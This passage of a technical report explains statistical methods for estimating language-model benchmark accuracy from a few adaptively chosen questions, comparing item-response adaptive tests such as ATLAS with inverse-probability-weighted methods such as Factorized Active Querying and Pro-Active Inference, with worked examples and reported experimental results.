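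Fink, König and Frey (2026), in *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing*, extended the method to three correlated abilities, so that it handles multiple skills as well as uncertainty about the items. They simulated tests of 30 or 60 items from a bank of 300, with calibration samples of 250 to 1,000. The Bayesian test consistently had less bias and a smaller mean squared error than the conventional one, especially for very high and very low abilities. Both studies used simulated answers, so they do not show how well the method works when real answers depart from the item response formula.

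A simpler approach is to calibrate the bank twice on separate groups of models, then use one set of parameters to select items and the other to score them. An item that looked highly discriminating by chance in the first group is unlikely to look that way again in the second, so the reported precision is less overstated. Van der Linden and Glas proposed a strategy based on this general idea in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, and Sun and colleagues list cross-validation among the methods that reduced the harm in their simulations. However, each calibration has only half the data, which is a serious drawback with 100 language models.

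Another option is to rely less on estimated information when selecting items. In simulations by Olea and colleagues, choosing items by difficulty alone almost eliminated the overstatement of information but made the ability estimates less accurate. A rule that chooses items almost at random at first and gradually gives more weight to information reduced the overstatement without losing accuracy. ATLAS's random draw from the five most informative items probably helps little, because in a large bank all five may have overestimated discriminations.

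Penalizing items with uncertain parameters has less support. Veldkamp and Verschoor compared ordinary selection with five more cautious methods, and none of the five had a lower average error than ordinary selection. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT) measuring health-related quality of life* suggests one reason. In its item bank, estimated discrimination correlated at 0.82 with its standard error, yet penalizing the highest estimates would barely have changed the ranking of the items. A penalty can make the reported precision more realistic even when the test selects the same items.

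Stronger models require recalibration and often new items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration, and the larger errors for later models on ARC support this. Evaluators can add the new models' adaptive answers to the calibration data, provided that the analysis keeps the answers that determined which items each model received. This takes less computation than running the full bank again.

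For benchmarks that mix several skills, Li and colleagues recommend content balancing, which requires each test to include a set share of items from each area. This prevents a route from omitting a skill, but a single score still combines the skills. Separate tests are safer when the skills are nearly unrelated. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a fixed test for truthfulness alone, its rankings on TruthfulQA correlated at 0.73 with those from the full benchmark. Spreading the same number of items over all eight benchmarks reduced the correlation to 0.60, partly because fewer items came from TruthfulQA.

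Finally, an evaluator can check whether the item parameters still fit as new answers arrive. Glas, in *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*, simulated three such checks for adaptive tests and found moderate to good power to detect changes in difficulty and guessing. But these checks need enough answers to each item. ATLAS gives each model an average of 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items, so 100 new models would produce less than one answer per item on average. Running a few of the new models on the whole bank would provide more answers per item, and those answers could also be used in the next calibration.

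## Random selection with recorded probabilities

An evaluator can estimate accuracy on the whole item bank from adaptively chosen items without trusting an item model, as long as every item in the bank has a known, nonzero chance of selection at each draw. These chances can differ widely between items and can change after every answer. The software logs the selected item's chance of selection with the answer, and later gives more weight to answers on items that were less likely to be selected.

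The idea comes from survey sampling. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It has also worked for evaluating search engines, where human assessors can judge only a fraction of the documents. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) combined adaptive random sampling with this weighting and produced estimates with almost no bias, unlike two adaptive methods that did not use it.

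### How the weighting works

Suppose a bank has four items, and a model would pass A and B and fail C and D. Its bank accuracy is 50%. The selection rule draws one item and favours items with a higher predicted chance of failure, with a 10% chance of drawing A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 40% for D. The expected pass rate is therefore 30%.

To correct this, the evaluator multiplies each item's chance of selection by four, the number of items, and divides the item's score by the result. A pass on A then counts as 1 / (4 × 0.1) = 2.5, a pass on B as 1.25, and a failure as 0. A pass on A counts twice as much as a pass on B because A is selected half as often. The average over many draws is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.5, which is the bank accuracy.

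A single draw is still very noisy, and an accuracy of 2.5 is impossible. Predictions can reduce the noise. The evaluator starts from the average predicted chance of passing over the whole bank, then adds the weighted residual, which is the difference between the actual answer and its prediction. An answer close to its prediction hardly changes the estimate, even if its weight is large.

| Item | Answer | Chance of selection | Estimate without predictions | Predicted chance of passing | Estimate with predictions |
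|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 10% | 2.50 | 90% | 0.800 |
| B | pass | 20% | 1.25 | 70% | 0.925 |
| C | fail | 30% | 0 | 40% | 0.217 |
| D | fail | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0.425 |

The predictions average 0.55. If the rule draws A, the residual is 0.1, and dividing it by 4 × 0.1 gives 0.25. Adding this to 0.55 gives an estimate of 0.80. Over many draws, the estimates with predictions also average exactly 0.5, but their standard deviation is 0.27, compared with 0.83 without predictions.

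Bad predictions do not bias the result. If the predictions were 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, almost the reverse of the truth, the estimates would still average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.86. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes more generally that a poor prediction function can lose much of the possible efficiency gain but does not introduce bias.

### Factorized Active Querying

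In January 2026, Wu, Nair and Candès applied this approach to language models in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), gets its predictions from a factor model, which is similar to an item response model but has several abilities instead of one. They fit the factor model to earlier models' answers, and FAQ updates its estimates of the new model's abilities after every answer.

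They call the estimator Pro-Active Inference. For a bank of N questions, each draw gives the estimate

φ = average prediction over the bank + (z − p) / (N × q)

Here z is the score on the drawn question (1 or 0), p is the predicted chance of passing that question, and q is the chance of selecting it. The final estimate is the average of φ over all draws.

It takes two lines to show that φ is unbiased. Given everything that happened before the draw, and summing over every question j in the bank,

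expected correction = Σ qⱼ × (zⱼ − pⱼ) / (N × qⱼ) = Σ (zⱼ − pⱼ) / N = bank accuracy − average prediction

expected φ = average prediction + (bank accuracy − average prediction) = bank accuracy

The predictions cancel, so they need not be accurate. But the software must fix both the predictions and the selection chances before it receives the answer. Every q must also be above zero, because a question that can never come up would drop out of the sum.

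The errors of successive draws form a martingale, like the score function in an adaptive ability test, so the final estimate is approximately normal when there are many draws, which gives a confidence interval for bank accuracy. The interval treats the model's answers as fixed, so it only reflects chance in which questions the software draws.

If the predictions were exactly right, selecting questions with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) would give the most precise estimate. This rule favours questions with p near 50% less strongly than selecting in proportion to Fisher information would. A question that the model has a 90% chance of passing is 60% as likely to be selected as one at 50%, although it provides only 36% as much information. FAQ combines this rule with a second one, used mainly early on, that favours questions whose answers would most improve the prediction of overall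 accuracy.

FAQ also reserves a share of the probability for a uniform draw from the whole bank. With the recommended share of 5%, every question keeps at least a twentieth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so its residual gets at most 20 times its uniform-sampling weight.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues replayed the method on stored answers from over 4,400 models to more than 21,500 questions. The questions formed two banks, MMLU-Pro with 12,032 questions and a combination of five benchmarks with 9,574. The older half of the models supplied the historical data, and the newer half served as test models. They ran the method 100 times on each test model at each of ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of the bank.

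They measured efficiency by effective sample size, the number of questions that uniform sampling would need for an equally narrow confidence interval. With a complete history, FAQ's effective sample size was four to five times its actual budget. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 under uniform sampling. FAQ's effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the strongest alternative at each budget, which the researchers picked with hindsight.

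The fivefold figure also overstates the gain over an ordinary pass rate. The uniform baseline includes each question independently at random, then divides the number of passes by the planned number of questions, so chance variation in the sample size adds noise. Its variance is proportional to the model's accuracy A, while the pass rate on a random sample of fixed size has variance proportional to A(1 − A). For a model with 40% accuracy, a fivefold gain over this baseline is a threefold gain over the ordinary pass rate. This calculation follows from the published formulas, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

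The 95% intervals contained the true bank accuracy close to 95% of the time. Coverage fell short by less than one percentage point even at the smallest budgets, and it did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

As the theory predicts, worse predictions reduced efficiency but not coverage. In the combined bank, the researchers divided the test models into quarters by how well the factor model predicted their answers in advance. The effective sample size was 2.6 times the budget for the worst-predicted quarter, where the factor model got 66% of answers right, and 5.4 times for the best-predicted quarter, where it got 80% right. Average coverage was between 94.6% and 94.9% in every quarter. When the researchers deleted the newest half of the historical models, the gain was still 3.3 to 3.6 times, and coverage was within 0.6 points of the target.

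These coverage results matter because the theory guarantees 95% coverage only in the limit of many draws. Wu and colleagues also used a standard inequality to calculate an interval whose coverage is guaranteed for any number of questions. With 1,200 questions, it extended 1.57 on either side of the estimate, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The smallest budget in the two main banks was about 240 questions, far more than ATLAS usually needs. In a separate trial on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Wu and colleagues report valid coverage with as few as about 30 questions. The factor model had no earlier GPQA results to learn from in that trial, and the gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.3 times.

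### Drawing each question only once

The January version can draw the same question twice, which wastes part of the budget. Removing used questions and scaling up the remaining probabilities to total 100% prevents this, but the estimator is no longer unbiased if it still uses the old probabilities.

Suppose the first draw from the four-item bank is D. The chances for A, B and C then rise from 10%, 20% and 30% to 17%, 33% and 50%. If the software still divides by the original chances, the estimates from the second draw average 0.83 instead of 0.5. When Wu and colleagues tried this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, coverage fell substantially at medium and large budgets, and the estimates were hardly more accurate.

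Using the new chances is not enough by itself, because the second draw can provide information only about the questions that remain. The estimate must also include the answers already known. In the October 2026 paper *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu and colleagues make both changes:

φ = (passes so far + predictions for all unused questions + (z − p) / q) / N

The first two terms are the p-IRT estimate of bank accuracy, using predictions from the factor model. The third term corrects this estimate for prediction error. The selection chance q now applies only to unused questions, each of which must have at least a fixed fraction of the chance it would have under uniform selection.

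The new version was more efficient than the old one on both language-model banks. At every budget, it also beat uniform sampling and prediction-powered inference, a simpler method that corrects predictions in the same way but selects questions uniformly.

The results were less favourable on other datasets. The researchers tested eight datasets, and every method had adequate coverage on seven. Uniform sampling was more efficient at every budget on two of those seven, a set of chemical compounds screened for activity against HIV and a Pew survey about online scams. Prediction-powered inference did better on both of these and on a malware dataset.

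This is probably because the software updates its predictions after every answer. On average, the first update improved the predictions for the language models but made them worse on the three datasets where the simpler method won. With updating switched off, Pro-Active Inference overtook prediction-powered inference on those three datasets and fell behind it on the language-model banks. An evaluator could run a small pilot to check whether updating helps before relying on it.

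*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method with different weights. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, this method was less efficient than Pro-Active Inference at most budgets on the language-model banks, but more efficient on the same three datasets.

The eighth dataset, with 223 frauds among 142,404 card transactions, showed a more serious problem. With 2.5% of the transactions checked, the nominal 95% intervals from Pro-Active Inference contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The initial predictions gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the adaptive rule seldom checked them. A run that misses such cases underestimates both the fraud rate and the uncertainty. An evaluator measuring how often a model gives a rare but dangerous answer could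 have the same problem.

### Why standard adaptive tests cannot use this correction

A rule that always takes the most informative item, like the one Hofmann and colleagues use, selects that item with probability 1 and every other item with probability 0, so weighting cannot recover bank accuracy.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 items and the test uses 50. Two models give the same answers to those 50 items, but one would pass 900 of the remaining 950 and the other only 100. The rule gives both models the same items in the same order, so their logs are identical, and any accuracy estimate computed from the logs is the same for both. Estimating performance on the remaining 950 items requires an item model or some other assumption about the unused items.

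ATLAS draws at random from the five most informative items, which is not enough to give every item a chance of selection. On HellaSwag, 5,595 of the 5,600 items have no chance of selection at the first draw. If the ranking of items never changed, only 45 different items could ever appear in a test of 41 items. In practice the ranking changes with the ability estimate, so more items can be selected, but those with low discrimination may never enter the top five.

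Mixing in some uniform sampling fixes the bias. Suppose the software picks the most informative of 1,000 items 90% of the time and draws uniformly from the whole bank the other 10%. Every item then has at least a 0.01% chance of selection, and the weighted estimate is unbiased.

But it is also imprecise. If every prediction is 50%, the standard error after 100 draws is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 uniform draws. The most informative item comes up so often that each of its answers has almost no weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the ten or so uniform draws. FAQ avoids most of this loss of precision by spreading its selection probabilities much more evenly over the bank.

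The evaluator can also estimate ability from the same log, ignoring the selection probabilities used to estimate bank accuracy. The uniform draws are less informative on average, so they make the ability estimate somewhat less precise, but they do not bias it.

### Comparing the two approaches

An item response model estimates ability directly, but it estimates accuracy on the full item bank only by predicting results on the unused items. This approach requires item parameters that hold for the new AI model and a selection rule that depends only on information included in the analysis. Under these conditions, the test can pick the best item every time.

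Weighting estimates accuracy on one question bank. The selection probabilities must be correct and above zero, and the model's answer to a question must not depend on which questions came before it. The selection rule can use almost anything, including leaderboard positions or a judge's reading of the transcript, as long as the software calculates the probabilities before each draw. Lost answers can also bias the estimate, because the recorded probability of selecting a question then differs from the probability of observing its answer.

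Statisticians also disagree in principle about inverse-probability weighting. In a Bayesian analysis with an item model, selection probabilities play no role once they have cancelled from the likelihood. *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) notes that standard Bayesian inference therefore gives no reason to use weighting, although many statisticians consider it more robust when the probabilities are known.

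The two approaches also fail differently. Errors in an item model can cause bias that remains when more items are added and that the standard error does not reflect. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that fill in all the missing results with a predictive model. The main problem with weighting is noise, which usually shows up as a wide confidence interval, but in the fraud data the intervals were too narrow.

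When the item model fits, it has a clear advantage on short tests. ATLAS achieved an average error of two percentage points on HellaSwag with 41 items. For an AI model with 80% accuracy, the pass rate on a random sample would need about 255 items to match that error. A weighted method three times as efficient would still need about 85.

Weighting is more attractive when the new model is much stronger than the earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) trained several methods on weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. The plain average over randomly chosen questions beat every method except one, which combined predictions with inverse-probability weighting and did about as well. When the test models resembled the training models, these two methods did significantly worse than the others.

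*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and also found that predictions were much worse for models stronger than those used for training. The paper's own method, based on the same kind of weighting, consistently beat the random-sample average even for stronger models, but the improvement was generally modest and still depended on how similar the new model was to the training models.
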